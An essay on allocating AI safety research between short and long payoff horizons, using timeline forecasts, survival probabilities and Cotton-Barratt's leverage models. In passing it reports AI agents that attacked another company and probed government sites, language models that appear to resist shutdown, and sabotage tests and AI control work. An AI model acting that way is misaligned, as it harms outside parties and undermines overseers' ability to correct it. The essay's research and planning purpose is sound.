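# Dividing AI safety research between short and long time horizons

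## The choice between research that pays off soon and research that pays off late

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep future AI systems from doing large, unintended harm. Some of it helps within months. For example, a team can test a new model for dangerous behaviour, and the company that built the model can act on the results before release. Other work may need a decade before it is useful, such as trying to define mathematically what it means for a machine to have a goal. Nobody knows whether researchers have that long. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, lists the dates that leaders of large AI companies have given for fully automating AI research, which range from mid-2027 to 2035. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median forecast of 2038 for world-changing AI, with a one-in-ten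 chance that it is more than a century away.

Anyone who funds AI safety research or chooses a career in it has to decide how much effort to put into work that will be useful in months, in years, or after a decade. If the field does only slow research and AI transforms the world in 2028, the research will be unfinished when people need it. If the change comes in 2045 instead, a field that worked only on quick fixes will have missed nearly twenty years in which it could have built a theory and trained researchers.

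### Dates, horizons and scenarios

Ord calls the event *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. He gives some rough markers, any of which would be enough: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that these markers differ a good deal from one another, and that people will argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord agreed that the markers are vague and could be met at different times. He kept them because he wants to know the date by which safety work must have had its effect. If he used a more precise threshold, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote workers, he would also have to forecast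 the time between that threshold and the date he cares about.

For planning, that seems a reasonable compromise, but it makes forecasts hard to compare. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which also published Ord's essay, counts the years to full automation of AI research and development. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) counted the years to roughly human-level general AI. The same person could make all three forecasts and give a different year in each without contradiction.

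A *timeline* is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, ideally expressed as a probability distribution over years. Ord's main claim is that this distribution should be broad. A project's *horizon* is the time from when work starts to when it has a useful effect. Ord estimates that a book's horizon is about five years, which covers planning, winning a contract, writing, waiting for the publisher, and then a year or more for the book to change enough minds to matter.

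A timeline is a belief about when transformative AI will arrive, while a horizon is how long a piece of work takes to pay off, which stays the same whoever is right about the date. People often confuse the two, and phrases like "short-timelines work" encourage this. A ten-year programme that begins in January 2027 ends in 2037, whether transformative AI arrives in 2032, when the programme is half done, or in 2045, eight years after it ends. A team can run a three-month test in either case, though if AI arrives in 2045 it might do better to wait and test the models of 2044. Expecting late arrival is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer slow work today. The slow work must also need to start now to finish in time, and Forethought notes that some work for late arrival does lose value if people put it off.

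A *scenario* is one possible future with a date attached. Forethought compares scenarios in which advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Cotton-Barratt compared the two decades after 2015 with about five decades after that. "Early" and "late" are unclear without dates, since Cotton-Barratt's early period covers nearly all the time up to Forethought's middle date.

Researchers can also tailor their work to a particular scenario, regardless of how long the work takes. A monitoring tool closely fitted to the language models of 2026 is a good bet if advanced AI arrives in 2028, when systems will probably look much the same, but a worse one if it arrives in 2035. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote, and he expects changes of similar size in the next nine years.

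The *portfolio* is everything people are doing about the problem. Cotton-Barratt suggested that it should include separate efforts for different scenarios, and he was wary of looking for a single strategy that handles all of them well. A project that is useless in half of the possible futures may still be worth doing if nothing else covers the half where it would help.

### Five kinds of work, from months to decades

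In a grant proposal to the Future of Life Institute, the Global Priorities Project divided the field into direct safety work, in case human-level AI comes soon, and theory and capability building, for more distant scenarios. Five points on the scale from early to late payoff are more useful than two categories. The figures below are rough and assume that humans do the work.

Testing and monitoring current models takes months. Testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, and monitors watch what it does in use. The work is quick because the model already exists and its behaviour can be observed without understanding how it works internally. Arb Research's list of work from 2025 includes a test environment for sabotage by AI agents, an open-source auditing tool and a joint evaluation exercise by Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards,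 documents of about 60 pages that describe its models. Such findings also go out of date quickly, because a result about one model may not hold for its successor.

Interpretability research tries to explain which computations inside a trained network produce which behaviour. It takes years, because researchers have to invent the methods as they go and then check them on networks whose true workings nobody knows. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, nevertheless lists it among the approaches with plausible short-term uses, along with AI control, which develops procedures for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert them. Interpretability includes both quick and slow projects. Reverse-engineering a whole network, for example, has a much longer horizon than building a better lie detector for next year's model. Researchers disagree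 about the mix. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's internal signals into parts a person can read, and gave the technique lower priority. Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* the same year.

A scientific theory of how networks learn might take five to ten years, though this is the least certain of the five estimates. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, that predicts how a network's training will go, what internal representations it will form and how well it will perform. Experimenters have unusually good data, because they can record every weight and every gradient (the signal that determines which way each weight moves). But the theory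 is hard to develop because a huge number of quantities interact nonlinearly and no one has found a simple description of the training data. Theorists make progress by studying simplified networks that they can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, and simple empirical laws. Simon and colleagues say that the general understanding is still primitive after decades of effort and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. They expect major progress on ten open problems "in the coming years" but give no date for a finished theory.

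Theory is also the clearest example of an approach that yields both early and late results. Developers already use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, to decide how to allocate their computing budgets. They also use methods for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. These early results mostly help people build models. The safety benefits that Simon and colleagues describe, firmer foundations for interpretability and a vocabulary precise enough for regulators, come later. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the current approach will deliver them. The commenter finds the theory impressive but sterile when applied to the leading language models, and takes that as a hint that theorists should be studying the data. If that is right, the safety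 benefits will probably take more than ten years.

Agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in a reasoning system, takes ten years or more to become useful in practice. Researchers are still deciding which questions to ask, many results depend on earlier ones, and someone must then connect the mathematics to the systems that companies build. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called this *serial depth*, meaning that some stages must follow one another, so adding people does not speed them up much. He was less sure of this factor than of any other in his essay, and the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most. Vladimir_Nesov cites agent foundations as research with no hope of practical use for decades "with human effort", but if AI systems can take over a half-finished theory,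 its horizon depends on how good those systems become.

Even research that pays off late can produce some of its value early, by raising questions that become useful years before any complete theory exists. Theorists were asking whether an artificial agent would resist shutdown long before anyone had a model worth testing for it. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at DeepMind investigated why current language models sometimes appear to do so.

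Founding a field or training researchers takes five to fifteen years. This work produces the people and institutions that then do the research. It is slow because students need years to become competent and more years to gain influence, and because growth compounds, so most of the benefit comes near the end. Ord's example is AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord did not know what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. This is one success, recalled by someone sympathetic to the field, and failed attempts are harder to find. Cotton-Barratt thought that encouraging people into safety careers could take decades to produce benefits. Forethought observes, however, that direct work aimed at scenarios where AI arrives early also builds a research community,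 which can turn to other problems if AI comes late.

### How the worry changed sides

In 2014, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for when roughly human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers in the field. He concluded that the next decade should go mainly to setting direction and building a movement, with research on specific risks to follow. Cotton-Barratt replied a year later that this could neglect the possibility that AI would arrive early. Almost everyone agreed that AI would probably come late, he wrote, but only people already working on the problem could prepare for it coming soon, and his simple model gave weak support for shifting effort towards that case. He added that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards. Forecasts have since shortened. A chart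 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Ord reproduces, shows the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus falling from about fifty years away to about five over a five-year period. By March 2026, Ord thought that people working on transformative AI were hedging strongly against early arrival, might even be betting on it, and were probably underrating work that needs five years or more.

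Ord's advice had changed less than the field had, since he favoured slow building in both years. Not everyone shares the new worry. Multiplier's *Timelines to what* (2026) gives early arrival extra weight but expresses uncertainty about whether the field's present division of effort is far off. One commenter on Ord's essay wants most people to concentrate on early arrival. Another thinks that the field is hedging against it badly, with too much work on alignment and too little on buying time. Ord admits that he cannot see the field's whole portfolio, so claims that it neglects either short or long horizons rest on impressions.

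### Funders, research groups and individuals

A funder and a researcher who agree on when AI will arrive can still be right to choose different horizons. A funder can split a budget across horizons, hold some of it back and change the split the next year, but money is slow to turn into research. If AI arrives in 2027, Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then, because new projects and new researchers take time. A researcher who already knows the field can start immediately. For reducing the risk of AI takeover, Forethought therefore expects direct work to do the most good if AI arrives near the start of a two-to-ten-year range, and money to do the most good if it arrives near the end.

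The skills of its people limit what a research group can work on. The group can carry two or three lines of work at once, but a new forecast does not turn a theorist into a tester. Leaders also have less control over what researchers work on than their formal authority implies. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". A group inside a company must also consider that the company might close it before a long project finishes.

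An individual can hardly split their effort between short and long time horizons. *Timelines to what* considers someone deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make each later year of work 40% more effective. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. With a spread of possible arrival dates, the degree is slightly better. It becomes the worse option when the author triples the weight on futures where the important decisions fall before 2029, a multiplier that the author warns may be totally wrong. A funder who was unsure about that multiplier could pay for some degrees and some immediate work, but the student has to choose one.

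### The order of the decisions

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* separates the question of which dates are likely from the question of in which of them effort has more impact, and observes that the first has had far more attention. A planner needs to answer both, first by assigning probabilities to dates and then by comparing what a unit of effort achieves if AI comes early and if it comes late. The planner can then value a single slow project by asking how much better than a quick one it must be to make up for the chance that it finishes too late. That value changes if AI systems could complete the work, so the planner needs to judge how likely that is before dividing money and people across horizons. Anyone who then commits to a ten-year programme has to set it up to last ten years and decide early what would count as a reason to stop.

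## Stating the uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives

To value a five-year project, a planner needs the probability that transformative AI will not arrive within five years. The planner can get this from a probability distribution over arrival years, but not from a single forecast year. Writing down such a distribution takes only a few figures.

### From a forecast to survival probabilities

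The planner first fixes a milestone and a starting date, then names the years by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The 50% year is the median, and the 80% interval runs from the 10% year to the 90% year. Most such distributions have a long right-hand tail, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. The median therefore usually falls after the mode, the single most likely year.

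The *survival probability* S(t) is the probability that the milestone has not arrived t years from now. It equals 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting early arrival, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year in his forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Counting from early 2026, S(1) is therefore about 0.90, S(4) about 0.50 and S(25) about 0.10.

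Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. If S(t) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after t years, his estimates give roughly S(3) = 0.90, S(5) = 0.80, S(12) = 0.50 and S(100) = 0.10.

Subtracting the survival probability at a later date from that at an earlier date gives the chance that transformative AI arrives between them. On Ord's numbers, the chance for 2031 to 2038 is 0.80 − 0.50, or 30%. Dividing the later probability by the earlier one gives the updated chance of reaching the later date without transformative AI, if it hasn't arrived by the earlier date. In 2026, a project due in 2038 has a 50% chance of finishing in time. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031 and the planner has learned nothing else, that chance rises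 to 0.50 / 0.80, or about 63%.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord's first argument for a wide range of dates is that informed people disagree. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who predicts a narrow range of years has to believe that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Ord thinks this is hard to justify, since in a disagreement between equals the other side is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

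His second argument is that many of these people, including Kokotajlo, hold wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same shape and overlapped considerably. Ord suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner. He also cites surveys by Grace and colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 80% intervals of the combined answers ran from years to centuries, and the forecast dates moved about 30% closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

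The second argument is useful even to someone who rejects the first. A planner who trusts only Kokotajlo still has to cover a range of about twenty-five years, with a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the leading comment on the essay. He gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He accepts what he takes to be Ord's thesis, that the distribution should span a wide range, but says that deferring to other experts does not make his estimate much later. He still wants most people to focus on early arrival, partly because he thinks their effort does more good in that case.

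Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, so that forecasters do not end up copying one another. This helps anyone who averages published forecasts, because averaging forecasts that already incorporate one another would count the same opinions several times. When he does account for other people's views, his distribution becomes a bit wider and its median later, but his probability of very early arrival also rises.

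How much a planner should defer depends on what the planner knows. Greenblatt has talked to a wide range of forecasters and thinks the arguments for early dates are good, but concedes that they are neither clear-cut nor easy for others to check. A funder who has not studied those arguments has little reason to prefer one expert's dates to another's, so Ord's advice fits the funder better. Views can change even after close study. In an earlier forum comment, Greenblatt described a median between 2035 and 2050, with perhaps a 25% chance in the following six years or so, as pretty similar to his own view.

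### Forecasts that moved both ways in a year

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. At the start of 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), they moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and set their forecast for superintelligence at 2034. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had pushed their forecasts later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

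By April the group was shifting towards earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own median for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the following dates for the same milestone.

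| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together and share a model, but their medians differ by two years and their 90% dates by forty. Kokotajlo's 80% interval is now just over three years wide, which makes him a weaker example for Ord's second argument than he was in March. Part of the difference comes from the question asked, since automating coding is an easier milestone than matching top experts at nearly everything.

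One of the group's simpler calculations shows how much the forecast date depends on the assumed doubling time. It assumes exponential growth in *coding uplift* minus one, where coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which Lifland and colleagues derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date becomes November 2027. With eight months, it becomes the middle of 2029.

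The starting value is also uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably an overestimate.

The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Before this revision, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before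 2028.

Their main reason was a study of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. The central finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. Lifland and colleagues translated these findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

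When something happens that a model rated so unlikely, its users have good reason to revise their estimates substantially, though it is less clear by how much. Lifland and colleagues tried several extrapolations, whose central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between them is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods draw on data from one company. They also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

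Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's cautions about its own estimate. The true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. On the other hand, METR's figure could understate future progress if automation spreads to more research tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take much of the judgement on trust.

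Readers of the study disagreed about how surprised to be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks much of the shift comes from people correcting an earlier failure to update. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The probabilities in Greenblatt's comment on Ord's essay may therefore be out of date.

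Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results implied. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. METR and Naam could both be right, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Naam focuses on messy ones. Their findings imply different dates for transformative AI if messy work turns out to limit the pace of AI research.

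Larger groups of forecasters gave later dates, although their most recent available figures predate METR's study. In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

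The Institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The expert panel's median probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists by then was 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by the panel's median date of 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. Treating 2050 as the panel's unconditional median would therefore overstate its confidence in arrival by that date by about ten percentage points.

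### Deliberate slowdowns and the late tail

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These assumptions are useful for estimating how soon transformative AI is technically possible. But a funder needs to know when it will actually arrive, which also depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

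AI companies chose to slow parts of their work in 2026. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. In September, the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported a broader halt. Neither pause lasted long enough to change a ten-year plan. thezvi's *AI #196* records that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

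A coordinated slowdown could matter much more. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow its improvement of models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out that he did so while METR was still examining Anthropic's data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. Amodei has since set out what he wants from legislation in a second essay. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has proposed tracking how well its base models predict text as a way to measure and pace progress. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast assumes no such slowdown, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

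A planner can include this possibility by taking a weighted average. If q is the probability of a serious slowdown, then

S(t) = (1 − q) × S_fast(t) + q × S_slow(t),

where S_fast and S_slow are the survival probabilities without and with the slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast for full-speed progress gives a 50% chance of arrival within two years. The planner thinks that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the chance of arrival to 10%. The overall chance of arrival is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, and S(2) rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The slowdown moves that probability to later years, which lengthens the tail.

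Technical limits also lengthen the range of possible arrival dates. The AI Futures Project explains in a blog reply that it projects growth in computing power and human labour to slow over time. If transformative AI has not arrived during the present rapid expansion, each later year may bring less progress towards it.

### An illustrative distribution

A planner in December 2026 might adopt the illustrative survival probabilities below. The five-year value is the average of Ord's 0.80 and the 0.50 implied by Greenblatt's comment. The other three are assumptions chosen to give a plausible curve.

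| Years from now, t | S(t) | Chance of arrival since the previous row | Average chance per year, if AI has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 25% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 20% | 7% |

In the first row, the third column counts from today. The remaining 20% is the probability that transformative AI arrives more than twenty years from now, or never. The median arrival date is between seven and eight years away, in about 2034. The last column gives the steady annual chance of arrival that would produce the fall from one survival probability, S, to the next. Between years five and ten, for example, S falls from 0.65 to 0.40, which corresponds to a 9% chance each year.

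The five-year value is flawed because Greenblatt's number is for the full automation of AI research, while Ord's is for transformative AI. If automated research comes first, as seems likely, the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after five years should be somewhat higher than 0.65. Both forecasts also date from several months before the planner's starting point.

The planner's distribution puts transformative AI later than the AI Futures Project does. The project's forecasters gave at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, while the planner gives transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving in the first year. The planner's distribution is earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose figures imply roughly a 60% chance that AGI, strictly defined, will not have arrived by 2050. The planner leaves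 only a 20% chance of arrival after 2046. Readers who find either group more persuasive can replace the four values and redo the calculations that depend on them.

### Planning errors

Planning only for the most likely period ignores most of the probability. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms and finds a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Thezvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they do not.

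Mixing milestones creates apparent disagreements about dates and can hide real ones. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, they found they were close to Lifland on both milestones, with a somewhat earlier date for automated coding and a later one for AI that outperforms top experts. No single label such as "short timelines" describes that position. Planners comparing forecasts should write the milestone and the assumptions about slowdowns beside every date, and should estimate the gap between milestones before converting a date for one into a date for another.

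Waiting for certainty won't work because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is nearly here. By then, in Ord's view, only the bluntest responses will still be possible. Another year of data may not narrow the range of plausible dates. When a reader asked whether the evidence from 2026 should reduce the uncertainty about automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If progress looks slower than expected, the forecast spreads over more years in the long right-hand tail. A planner can revise the forecast each year, but has to fund some research in the meantime.

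## Comparing effort aimed at early and late arrival

To decide where to put the next researcher, a planner needs to consider both how likely each scenario is and how much good the work would do in it, because a year of work may do far more good in one scenario than in another. *Leverage* is how much good a unit of effort does if a given scenario occurs. To compare two scenarios, the planner multiplies each one's probability by its leverage. If early arrival is half as likely as late arrival, but a researcher achieves three times as much if arrival is early, the next researcher should prepare for early arrival.

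Cotton-Barratt built a model for this comparison in 2015. The inputs have changed a great deal since then, but most current arguments about leverage correspond to a term in the model.

### Why an extra year of work is worth less in a bigger field

Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple model of this uncertainty. It assumes that a problem is solved once the work put into it reaches a fixed difficulty D, and that any less work achieves nothing. The planner doesn't know D, so they spread their probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible value x to a highest plausible value y. D is then as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000.

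The chance that a total of z researcher-years solves the problem is

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and the chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference is the slope of that curve,

dP/dz = 1 / (z × w), where w = ln(y/x).

For example, let x be 100 and y be 1,000,000, so that w is about 9.2. A total of 1,000 researcher-years gives a 25% chance of success, and 10,000 gives 50%. Every doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points. One more researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points at a total of 1,000, and a tenth of that at 10,000.

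*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* traces these logarithmic returns to the assumption that a problem's importance and tractability stay the same however much effort has already gone into it. Under this assumption, a 1% increase in effort brings as much progress in a large field as in a small one.

The value of an extra year of work today depends on how much work the field will have done by the time it needs the solution, rather than on how much it has done so far. The extra year matters only if the field would otherwise have fallen just short. If AI arrives late, the field will have had longer to work and will probably have grown, so a single researcher is less likely to change the outcome.

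### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years, and L is the same problem if it arrives between twenty and seventy years from now. He left out the possibility that AI takes longer still, on the grounds that current work would matter less in that case. For either problem X:

- p(X) is the probability that people will face X.
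- r(X) is the total resources that X will have received by the time people need a solution, counting work only to the extent that it is relevant.
- n(X) is how useful a unit of work on X is if someone does it now, compared with work done shortly before AI arrives. It accounts for *nearsightedness*, Ord's term for how poorly we can tell what will be useful against a distant problem.
- m(X) is the probability that one extra unit of work solves X.
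- v(X) is the expected value of that extra unit.

The value of an extra unit is the chance of facing the problem times the chance that the unit solves it, so v(X) = p(X) × m(X). With logarithmic returns, m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X). The width w drops out if the two problems are about equally uncertain. Leaving it out does little harm even if they are not: if the difficulty of one problem spans six orders of magnitude and the other spans three, the error is only a factor of 2. Dividing the value of early work by the value of late work gives

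v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

A result above 1 favours work on early arrival. The resource ratio has L in the numerator because a problem that will receive more work gains less from each extra unit.

This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was unrealistic, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption. In the growth model, each field expands exponentially, driven by the attention and work it has already received. If someone raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. Under logarithmic returns, a permanent 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline falls, so future resources no longer matter. What matters is how much today's unit adds in percentage terms, which depends on h(X), the work people have done on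 X up to now:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked, to estimate the four ratios. They discussed only the first ratio as a group before answering.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), probability | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L), relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
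| r(L)/r(S), total resources | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S), work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, which makes extra work on early arrival about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes extra work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose models that err in opposite directions and expected the true value to fall between their results.

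Five to eight colleagues are a very small sample, and their answers varied widely. Multiplying the lowest answers for the direct model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably no one held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The resource ratio, r(L)/r(S), had the most influence. With the other two inputs at their medians, early work comes out ahead whenever this ratio is above 3. Four of the five respondents put it above 3, and one put it below.

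Uncertainty about resources also weakens the case for early work. The value of a unit depends on 1/r, so the planner should average 1/r rather than r. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to receive 2 times or 18 times as much work as the early one. The average of r is 10, but the average of 1/2 and 1/18 is 1/3.6. Entering 10 in the direct model gives 3.3, while entering the correct figure of 3.6 gives 1.2.

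The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt said. If the chance of success rose with the square root of resources instead, a tenfold difference in resources would change the value of an extra unit by a factor of only 3.16. The direct model would then give a ratio of 1.04, almost exactly a tie.

The Global Priorities Project explains that the assumption can also fail when a problem includes a large, predictable amount of labour on top of the uncertain part, because any total below that amount is sure to fail. This could matter a lot for early arrival. If alignment needs at least 5,000 researcher-years and the field will have done only 3,000 by 2029, one more researcher-year aimed at 2029 achieves nothing. The formula would still assign it a high value, because the early total is small.

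AI safety is also a field of many problems rather than one problem with a single threshold. Cotton-Barratt, who discussed fields in a separate piece, suggested that they might show logarithmic returns in hindsight as well as in expectation. If so, partial progress has some value and a hard minimum is less of a worry. That seems right for testing and monitoring, but less so for a theory of agents, which may be of little use until it is nearly complete.

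### The same models with a five-year cut-off

Cotton-Barratt's twenty-year cut-off is no longer useful, since the illustrative distribution for December 2026 gives an 80% chance of arrival within twenty years. If "early" instead means within five years and "late" means between five and twenty years, the distribution gives a 35% chance of early arrival and 45% of late, so p(S)/p(L) is 0.78, compared with 0.22 in 2015.

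A planner can estimate resources from the field's growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical safety staff grows by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%. If staff growth has been steady, the cumulative work also grows by about 21% a year. If early arrival typically comes after two and a half years and late arrival after ten, the late problem receives 1.21^7.5, or about 4.2, times as much work as the early one. There is no newer estimate of nearsightedness, so the old median of 1.5 stays.

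The direct model then gives 0.78 × 1.5 × 4.2, or about 4.9. The table also shows how far each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, to produce a tie.

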